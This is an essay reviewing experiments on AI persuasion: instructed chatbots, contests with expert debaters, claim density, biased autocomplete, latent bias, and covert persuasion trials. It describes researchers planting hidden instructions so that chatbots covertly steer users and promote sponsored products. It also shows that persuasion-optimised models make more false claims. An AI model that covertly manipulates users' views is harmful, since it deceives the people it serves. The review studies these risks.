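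On their account, language models do both. A model condenses an enormous body of writing and lets people reorganise it, for instance by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. Someone who asks for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training text. The resident who asks about the depot likewise gets a condensed version of what many people have written about housing, even though it feels like talking to one adviser.

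Farrell and colleagues think that seeing models as cultural technologies makes their potential impact look larger, though they do not know whether the consequences will be as great as those of print or markets. They also point out that societies had to build institutions to limit the damage from earlier technologies, and had to keep revising them. These included editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators for markets.

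The analogy works less well for developers' choices. Millions of buyers and sellers set the price of flour, whereas a single developer decides how its model should answer. Farrell and colleagues mention the tens of thousands of workers who rate models' answers, but mostly as another source of human knowledge in the system. Their warning about concentrated ownership is mainly about who profits. Their account therefore better explains how a model can pass on values that nobody chose than how a developer's chosen values reach users. A newspaper with an editor is a closer comparison for chosen values.

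Two of the four, Farrell and Shalizi, developed the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they accept that AI is not just one of the social technologies of the past. They point out that the most advanced language models are so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals, while companies can change the models behind feeds and advertising much faster. This weakens the claim that central updates are unique to chatbots, although a developer can revise a chatbot's system prompt without training anything. The comparison with library catalogues that they and their colleagues made in 2025 has also become harder to defend, because OpenAI's dots read users' email and raise matters unprompted, which no catalogue does.

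### The difference that remains

The table compares four older media on the six features from the case for novelty. "Search" means the ranked list of links, without the AI-written answers that some search engines now add.

| Feature | Print | Broadcasting | Search | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the user's own objections | No, apart from slow exchanges such as letters pages | Rarely, for example in phone-ins | Partly, since users can search for each objection | No, though other users may reply |
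| Covers every subject | Yes, across many titles | Only what fits the schedule | Yes | Most subjects, but the user has limited control over which |
| Composes the content | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Takes over steps of reasoning | Sometimes, as in editorials and buying guides | Sometimes, as in commentary | A little, by suggesting which sources matter | A little, by suggesting what matters |
| One update changes its conduct towards all users | Only for one title's readers, from the next edition | Yes, for everyone watching the channel | Yes | Yes |
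| Looks like neutral information | Maps and reference books do, leaflets do not | News bulletins often do | Usually | The order of posts often does |

Every feature said to make AI new appears at least partly in some older medium. The argument for novelty depends most on two of them, composing the content and being able to change it for everyone at once, and broadcasters do both. Until 1955, the BBC was Britain's only television broadcaster, so its staff decided what every viewer would see and could change it the same evening. If developers' values matter because of these two features, the BBC's values mattered for the same reason.

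The BBC could not make a separate programme for each viewer, on a subject the viewer had chosen, and revise it when she objected. Everyone saw the same bulletin, so a politician who thought it unfair could complain about a particular sentence, and a newspaper could print that sentence. Feeds are different for each user and mostly hidden from outsiders, which is why both teams studying X needed browser extensions to see them. But feeds consist largely of other people's posts. A chatbot's developer has a broadcaster's control over the words, while each user gets a separate, private version, as with a feed, and can also get replies.

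The weak reading of premise 2 still holds in this narrower form. AI systems combine old features in a new way, but that does not show that the combination is more powerful. Fox News changed votes without answering anyone's objections, and a chatbot might change very few minds even if it answers every one.

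## What happens when an AI is told to persuade

Researchers can test premise 1, that AI answers change what people believe and choose, most directly by instructing a language model to argue for one side and measuring how much people's attitudes shift. The conditions favour the model, because its only task is to persuade and the participants have agreed to take part. These experiments don't test premise 3, because the researchers decide which side the model takes.

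### The largest set of experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers instructed 19 language models to argue for stances on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to ten rounds of messages with a model, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could collect their fee after two rounds, but the average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes.

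Part of this work tested whether a conversation persuades people more than a written message does. Participants who talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved about 9 points towards its side, while those who read a 200-word argument by the same model moved 6.1 points. For GPT-4.5, a later and probably larger model, the figures were 10.5 and 6.9. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments deserve more weight because their size made small differences easier to detect. But a nine-minute conversation probably contains much more than 200 words of argument, so its advantage may come partly from the amount of argument and not only from the model's replies to what people say.

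### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models and their instructions. Larger models persuaded better when all the models had the same post-training, but size had no reliable effect among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 3.5 points higher on persuasion than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. That difference is larger than the 3.2 points the researchers estimate a hundredfold increase in computing power would add. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the later version more persuasive, but its post-training choices apparently had that effect.

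The researchers then tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. In one, models learned to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this did not make them detectably more persuasive. The other used a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change the participant's view. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a small, openly available model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a group with modest resources could build a persuasive chatbot without going through a large developer.

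The researchers also tested eight instructions to the model, and the most effective was to provide facts and evidence. Telling the model to appeal to participants' moral values, or to use the sympathetic questioning that some doorstep campaigners practise, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on the attitude shift |
|---|---|
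| Ten times the computing power in the first stage of training, across all models | +1.6 points |
| OpenAI's later version of GPT-4o instead of the earlier one | +3.5 points |
| A reward model choosing the replies of openly available models | +2.3 points |
| A reward model choosing the replies of models that companies had already post-trained | +0.6 points |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations | +0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero |
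| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 points |
| Information about the individual participant | +0.4 points |

The effect in the last row is small, given the concern about political messages tailored to personal data. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and her reasons for it, and others had also trained on details such as age and party. None of these methods added more than a point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found that GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive overall than its general ones. In the housing example, a chatbot would gain little from knowing the resident's age and voting record. It could still gain from answering her objection about parking, since the models in these conversations could respond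 to objections with or without a profile.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

Accuracy fell in several of the comparisons. The later GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the earlier version. A language model did most of the fact-checking, but its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample.

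The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It is more likely that the false claims appear because a model runs short of well-supported points when it has to produce many. When told to use facts, the later GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise.

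### Voters and candidates

Most people have thought little about most of the 707 policy issues, so their opinions on them may be easy to change. Opinions about a presidential candidate should be harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. They ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

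Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the American conversations moved preferences between the candidates by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. They compare this with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, though people's ratings can change without changing their votes. A further experiment, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, produced a shift of more than 10 points. Well-known candidates may leave less room for persuasion, which would explain the difference.

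Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump model. The equivalent gap for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada the gaps were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. Each gap is between groups that heard opposite arguments, so it combines the effects of two conversations. The pro-Harris conversation alone raised the share intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 points.

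In the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee reasonably questioned whether 2 or 3 points would matter in a national election, where voters hear many competing messages, and suggested that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. That could have put them on guard, in which case a covert attempt might work better, or encouraged them to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

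In all three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had instructed them to stay factual. Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge. If so, two campaigns could give the same model equivalent instructions and get advocacy of different quality.

### Conversations and campaign advertisements

Most of these experiments compare an AI's arguments with no persuasion or with arguments for the other side. Premise 2 needs a comparison with an earlier tool. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides one. The experiment, run in August 2025, tested arguments that immigrants in the country illegally should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. The researchers randomly assigned Americans to talk to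 one of four models, watch a 30-to-60-second video of a person making the same case, or watch something unrelated. The conversations raised the share in favour by 20.3 percentage points and the video raised it by 13.5.

A second comparison, on the minimum wage, is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank. The researchers instead used the effect of a similar advertisement from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. They estimated that the advertisement moved 5.9% of people, compared with 13.6% for the models. In both comparisons, the AI also had more time than the advertisement. The typical conversation had seven turns and contained 614 words from the chatbot. A fairer test would separate the effect of the technology from that of message length by comparing a conversation with several advertisements that together take as long to watch.

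In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 again along with three newer models, bringing the total to seven. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people on average, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 11.8%. These figures count people who crossed into agreement with the side the model argued for, so they aren't comparable with shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. They would include someone who moved from 49 to 51 on that scale but not someone who moved from 10 to 45.

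The models were more effective when they argued for the liberal side of each issue. But everyone in this second experiment heard the case against their own opinion, so the people who heard liberal arguments had started out opposed to them, and may have been easier to persuade. The models argued for the side they were given in every conversation but one, in which Claude discussed both sides instead. At least on these two issues, then, the developers had left the choice of side to whoever wrote the instructions.

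### A contest with skilled persuaders

A skilled person is a harder opponent for a chatbot than an advertisement, because a person can reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Kobi Hackenburg, of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, led both this work and the *Science* experiments.

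Some of the human persuaders were ordinary members of an online survey panel, and others from the same panel had won places through a four-round persuasion tournament. The researchers also recruited debaters who had competed at world championships and professional canvassers who had each held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for about an hour and a half and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

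In the first three experiments, participants each discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, typically for 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group instead discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

The AI systems shifted attitudes by about 14 points, more than any group of people did. They beat the debaters by 6.0 points and the canvassers by 5.9, and no individual person did better than the AI average. Among participants who had initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

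The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In the same experiment, the researchers slowed some of the AI systems and shortened their messages to match the debaters from the first experiment.

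| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | — |

Controlling the delay was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the target each day so that the final average would meet the goal. For example, if the goal was 51 words and the first half of the conversations had averaged 61, the target for the second half would be 41. This matched the overall average but not the length of each message.

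With these limits, the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters. It may still have been better than uncoached debaters, who had trailed the unrestricted AI by more than the coached debaters had, but that comparison draws on two separate experiments.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Their conversation partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

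This counts against the objection that chatbots change only what people say in questionnaires. But the choice cost participants little, since the money was a bonus they had just received. The setting also suited the AI. Everyone communicated by text, so the canvassers lost any advantage they have in person. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or start typing before a reply arrived, and they were strangers to the participants. A friend who knows why the resident is worried about the depot might do better than a world-class debater.

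If both sides in a dispute can use the same model, the model's persuasive skill gives neither an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developer could still affect the outcome by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Developers' values would then matter even when somebody else writes the instructions.

### Claim density

The researchers' explanation for the AI's lead is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims made in a conversation. "The council's plan includes 90 flats at reduced rents" is such a claim, whether or not it is true, whereas "the town needs to look after young families" is not. The explanation has four steps:

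1. The unrestricted AI writes messages more than five times as long as a debater's, and sends them almost immediately.
2. It therefore makes more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation compared with about 12 when the researchers limit its length and speed.
3. More claims give a person more reasons, or apparent reasons, to change her mind.
4. She therefore moves further towards the AI's side.

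The third step could work in several ways, which the experiments cannot distinguish. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one point a person cares about, such as parking. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

Participants' ratings of their conversation partners fit this account. When the AI was held to human length and speed, participants rated its arguments, and how much they had learned, nearly 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only six or seven points, and it seemed more human to them. People who relied mainly on stories, shared values or attentive questions were also no more persuasive than people who relied on facts.

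The researchers compared 13 conditions, each with its own human or AI persuaders, by plotting the average number of claims against the average attitude shift. They used a logarithmic scale for claims, so going from 6 to 12 counts as much as going from 12 to 24. A straight line accounted for 89% of the variation between conditions (R² = 0.89), and it fit about as well among the human conditions alone and among the AI conditions alone. In a separate analysis of individual conversations, the difference between human and AI persuaders was close to zero once the researchers allowed for the number of claims.

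Claim density could account for nearly all the difference between these groups, but this correlation doesn't show that adding claims to a conversation would change anyone's mind. The conditions also differed in message length, speed, choice of model and the skill of the persuaders, and any of these might produce both more claims and more persuasion. Thirteen averages are too few to separate so many influences. They also hide differences between people, so some participants may have been put off by too many figures despite the strong relationship between groups.

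The limits on the AI's length and speed are better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. But the limits changed the number of words, the delay and the number of claims together. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, though that comparison is also correlational. A cleaner experiment would give people messages of equal length at equal speed, some with twelve checkable claims about the depot and others with three.

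In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the instructions at random. The instruction to provide facts raised both claim density and persuasion. Across all conditions, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in effects, about half its share in the later contest.

The other two teams found less support for telling models to use facts. Chen and colleagues tested the same instruction and found no overall gain. It slightly helped Claude and Grok, but GPT-5 moved only 11.0% of people with it, compared with 20.4% when told simply to persuade. Ratings of how prominently a conversation featured sources and numbers were unrelated to attitude change. Suggestions for action, such as contacting a representative, were strongly related to it, although a model may make them mostly to people who already seem convinced. The ratings measured the prominence of evidence, not the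 number of claims, so they do not directly contradict the 13-condition result. But these findings suggest that telling a model to use facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

Lin and colleagues instead told some models to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, this cut the rise in intended votes for Poilievre from 7.2 to 2.5 percentage points, but made no significant difference for Carney or either Polish candidate. So claim density is a good explanation of the contest with debaters, but probably only part of the explanation elsewhere.

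The accuracy of the claims mattered surprisingly little. In the 13-condition comparison, counting only accurate claims gave a worse fit (R² = 0.75) than counting them all. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up (r = 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling well informed.

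If people can't tell which claims are false during a 14-minute conversation, a false claim will persuade them about as well as a true one. This may help explain why language models can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. It also makes it harder to define persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. They are free to check all 37 claims, but that would take most of an afternoon. Much of the responsibility for the claims' accuracy therefore passes to the developer and whoever writes the instructions.

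### How long the effect lasts

Even a brief change of mind might affect a vote or a donation, but lasting changes matter more for the claim that AI systems pass on values. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their first *Science* experiment again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month.

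The longest follow-up comes from the contest with expert persuaders. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from its first three experiments rated the same issues again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

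A small effect remained after most of a year, which makes it hard to dismiss the results as politeness towards the researchers. The AI's lead over people shrank from between 4 and 6 points to 1.5, and a person whose rating is 1.9 points higher has barely changed her view. The researchers registered their plans for the main experiments in advance but not their plan for the follow-up, though they found no sign that selective drop-out explained the AI's remaining lead.

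Repetition matters because the effects fade. A single conversation about the depot would probably have little effect by next year, but someone who consults a chatbot every week might encounter the same emphasis again before the last effect has faded. Nobody in these experiments talked to a persuasive model often enough over a long enough period to show whether the effects would add up or wear off.

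### Moral judgments in Hong Kong

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this pattern of decay, and its subject is closer to values than policy opinions are. In a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults each read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and rated how immoral they were from 1 to 9. After four of the scenarios, participants discussed the event for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. After the other four, they discussed something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each scenario again after the discussion, and 47 participants gave a third rating about two weeks later.

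The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. On average, high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings, which only about half the participants gave, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings in the control condition stayed close to 5.4 through the follow-up.

The chatbot therefore always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a participant's usual view of the manager is a 6, but she is in a bad mood and answers 8. If she is asked again, she will probably answer closer to 6, even if nobody has tried to persuade her.

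The steady control average does not rule out a drift towards the middle of the scale. If one control rating drops from 8 to 7 and another rises from 2 to 3, both have moved towards the middle, but the average is still 5. The researchers' overall index of persuasion has a similar weakness. For the scenarios that participants discussed with the persuasive chatbot, it counts any move in the direction the chatbot pushed as persuasion. In the control condition, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so opposite changes cancel out.

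To address this problem, Teng and colleagues' supplement divides the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. In this comparison, ratings changed significantly right after the conversation only where the chatbot had tried to change them. The evidence is reasonably good for strictness (p = 0.008), but the result for leniency is only just significant (p = 0.045). Regression to the mean probably does not explain the immediate shift.

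The two-week result is much less certain because the supplement compares only the second and third ratings. High control ratings fell significantly over those two weeks, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered did not. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the control ratings may have been falling towards the lowered ones, in which case the chatbot only sped up a change that would have happened anyway. To test this, they would have to compare the change from the first rating to the third with the change in control ratings that started at the same level.

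The control conversations create another difficulty, because participants who spent five minutes talking about cats did not spend that time thinking about the manager. Thinking it over might have moderated their judgment without any persuasion. Participants also found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, from which the researchers infer that they did not notice the attempt to influence them. But people can like a chatbot and still notice that it is arguing for something.

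The study still provides decent evidence that a five-minute conversation can immediately change a moral rating, but no secure evidence of a lasting change in anybody's values. A repeat of the study could settle much of this by choosing at random which direction the chatbot argues. Half of its arguments would then push ratings away from the middle, against regression to the mean.

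## What happens when nobody asks the AI to persuade

The resident who asks about the bus depot wants information, and nobody has told the chatbot to persuade her. Experiments on this kind of everyday use differ in where the model's bias comes from. In some, researchers plant a bias by giving the model hidden instructions. In others, they look for latent bias by comparing a model's ordinary answers with another source. Planting a bias can show how much influence a developer could have if it wanted to. It probably overstates how much chatbots influence people now, because researchers tend to make the planted bias stronger and more consistent than an ordinary model's.

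A model can also change minds without leaning to one side or being told to persuade. In one condition of the experiments in *Just the Facts*, talking to an AI with no persuasive aim reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, which was not detectably less than the reduction from an AI told to persuade. Conspiracy theories are a special case, because nearly all the evidence is on one side and an accurate answer is itself an argument against them. The evidence about the flats is more mixed, so the effect of an answer depends more on what it emphasises.

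### Writing with a biased assistant

Writing assistants suggest the next few words as someone types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society on a mock Reddit page. A control group wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whenever they paused. A hidden instruction made the model argue either that social media was good or that it was bad. The side it argued affected both what people wrote and their answers to a survey afterwards.

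Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a strong bias to explore what such a tool could do, but they had difficulty keeping it on one side. When a participant argued strongly for the opposite view, the model tended to continue her argument, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before her latest sentence. An ordinary assistant with a slight bias would probably have followed the writer's view.

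Some of the same researchers then tested more contested subjects. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with 2,582 participants. *Science Advances* published them in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included standardised testing in schools, the death penalty, voting by felons, fracking and genetically modified organisms, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

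People's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, both in what they wrote and in a survey after the task. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a news aggregator's summary on Particle.news, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of the scale's range. If answers had an SD of 1.2 points, which is plausible but not a figure from the study, the shift would be about 0.4 SD. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the shift appeared across political topics and among participants of all leanings.

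The experiments also compared an interactive assistant with an older format, static text containing the same suggestions. The assistant shifted attitudes more, according to the summary in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026). Because the suggestions were the same, the difference must come from how people received them. This supports premise 2 more directly than most experiments do, although a page of suggestions is a poor substitute for a well-written leaflet.

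According to Digital Watch, the researchers' explanation is that users effectively write the biased views themselves. Psychologists have found that people partly infer what they believe from what they do, so someone who has just written three sentences against the death penalty may conclude that she opposes it. But Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, so accepting the assistant's wording can't be the whole explanation. These people may have put the assistant's ideas into their own words, or been influenced just by reading them. They may also differ from other users in ways that affect their opinions.

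### Why warnings did not help

Most participants were unaware of the assistant's influence. Warning them before or after the writing task did not reduce it.

Labels have had similarly little effect in other settings. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as drug imports. The arguments shifted support by nearly 10 percentage points, with no meaningful difference between people who thought the author was an AI, people who thought it was a human expert, and people who knew nothing about the author. In a Princeton study described in City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas*, 2,012 people each chose a book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a language model promoted the sponsored titles, 61% of people chose one. A "sponsored"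 label reduced this only to 55.5%.

A warning that an assistant is biased may fail because it doesn't identify the missing considerations. If the depot answer were labelled "this chatbot may favour building", the resident would still have to work out what a fair answer would have included. She could discount the whole answer, but then she would also be discounting its accurate rent figures.

In Science News, Naaman calls the influence of autocomplete "the subtlest of manipulations". That description fits a planted bias better than a latent one that nobody intended.

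### Answers with a latent bias

Shu, Karell and colleagues tested whether a model's ordinary answers influence opinion. They asked 1,912 people to read accounts of a historical strike and a student protest, written by either GPT-4o or Wikipedia's editors. Metro's *AI-chatbots sturen ongemerkt je mening, blijkt uit onderzoek* (2026), a Dutch newspaper report on the study, says that people who read the AI's accounts had slightly more liberal views afterward than people who read Wikipedia's. When the researchers gave the AI a more conservative slant, opinions moved in that direction. The researchers stress that the differences were small.

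This is good evidence that factual summaries can influence opinion when nobody has asked for persuasion, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o's account was the biased one. Wikipedia's editors also choose what to include, and their account may have leaned the other way. Comparing the two texts measures only the difference between their effects, so it doesn't show how much either one changed readers' opinions. But that difference is what matters for someone who used to look things up on Wikipedia and now asks a chatbot. Karell told Metro that the companies making these models could influence how people think, which he called an uncomfortable idea. Metro adds that it is much easier to see how a Wikipedia article was written than how a chatbot produced its answer.

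Researchers can also miss a latent bias by assuming that a model leans the same way on everything. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model could be liberal on average but conservative on climate change. Researchers who expected the model to make people more liberal about the climate would then find no such effect, even if it were influencing them. They therefore have to measure the model's lean separately for each topic.

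Ordinary answers also vary between users. Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) had 160 ChatGPT users in five states send the same political questions through their own accounts. They sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two other language models rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone barely changed.

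The raters found only 2 outright recommendations in 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The researchers repeated the audit about a week after the election, asking whom users should have voted for. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. Most of these favoured Democrats. The lean towards the user's own party was slightly weaker in the second audit and no longer statistically significant.

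These audits measure what ChatGPT wrote, not whether anyone changed their mind. But they suggest that political influence in ordinary use may come partly from reinforcing what people already think, which most persuasion experiments are not designed to detect. If the resident had complained about traffic in earlier conversations, the answer she gets about the depot might begin with traffic.

### Conversations that recommend nothing

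Rahman and colleagues tested a subtler kind of influence, in which a chatbot changes how much each consideration counts in someone's decision without recommending anything. In their example, a person has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner wants to stay. A chatbot could present considerations on both sides but say more about the career than about the relationship.

Their experiment had three rounds. In each round, 200 American adults read a real person's dilemma, wrote advice for that person and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, most of them first spent up to ten minutes discussing the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini. The researchers instructed the models to help people think and not to recommend an action or promote any values. The control group instead read a fixed list of considerations that the researchers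 compiled from the same three models.

The questionnaire distinguishes personal values, such as ambition and independence, from social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. After the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones than the control group did. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 SD, depending on the model, and came mainly from values concerned with one's own success. The difference shrank to nearly zero by the third round, which involved a new dilemma and no AI.

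The cause of the shift is unclear. The control group also read AI-written considerations, so the experiment isolates the effect of having a conversation. But no group talked to a human, and talking a dilemma through with anybody might make people think more about individual success. All three models moved people in much the same direction, so the particular values of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google are unlikely to be responsible, though the companies may have made similar choices or trained their models on similar text. The estimates are also imprecise because each group had about 50 people.

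The third round also does not establish that the effect wears off within minutes. The new dilemma may have brought different values to mind, and the shift might have returned if participants had gone back to the earlier dilemma. Even a very brief shift could matter for someone who decides during the conversation.

The style of an answer also affects how much it changes people's views. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 Americans rate factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI's response to each one and then rate it again. The researchers varied how confident the responses sounded and how much detail they gave, such as statistics and cited sources. Participants could not leave the slider at 50, so they had to take a side.

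Detailed responses with moderate confidence changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also shifted people's ratings, but led fewer people to switch sides. A reply that cites the council's rent figures and says the flats will "probably" help might influence the resident more than one that says they clearly will. Surprisingly often, participants moved away from the AI's position, in many cases because they had misunderstood which side it supported. Participants were directed to the AI's response and asked to reconsider their views, so the effects may be smaller when people read an answer in passing.

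### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these experiments gave people a topic and made sure they engaged with it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI systems can persuade people in studies better than experts can, but argues that this ability does not carry over to the real world. The absence of visible effects is fairly weak evidence for that claim, because there is no control group outside an experiment, and it would be very hard to trace a change of a point or two in public opinion to chatbots.

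A field experiment provides that control group. Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the comparison between chatbots and campaign advertisements, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Another used an unmodified version of the chatbot.
- The remaining group used the unmodified version and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

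Kalla (2026) reports in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If opinions on a 0 to 100 scale had an SD of 25, as in the invented housing survey, the shifts would be 0.85 and 9 points.

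The covert effect is so small that it could easily be due to chance. If the three groups were equal in size, random differences between two of them would often reach 0.05 SD and occasionally 0.08, though allowing for people's starting opinions would make these differences smaller. The true effect is very unlikely to be anywhere near 0.36.

This is the best evidence so far that covert political persuasion through a chatbot has little effect in ordinary use. It is less clear whether covert arguments are weak or people rarely encountered them. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets could go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy. If the average covers everyone in the group, as is usual in such experiments, it includes people who never gave the chatbot a chance to argue. The table shows how large the effect on the others would have to be to produce that average, assuming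 people who never discussed the policy did not change their views.

| Invented share of the group who discussed the policy | Effect on those people that would give an average of 0.034 SD |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.034 SD |
| Half | 0.068 SD |
| A quarter | 0.14 SD |
| One in ten | 0.34 SD |

In the last case, a covert argument would be almost as persuasive as an open conversation, but few people would ever have encountered one.

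The design lets researchers tell these cases apart. The covert chatbot and the unmodified one should behave the same way until somebody mentions the policy, so the hidden instruction can't affect who mentions it. Researchers could therefore fairly compare people who mentioned the policy to the covert chatbot with people who mentioned it to the unmodified one. Comparing people who mentioned the policy with people who didn't would mostly measure differences in their interest in economics.

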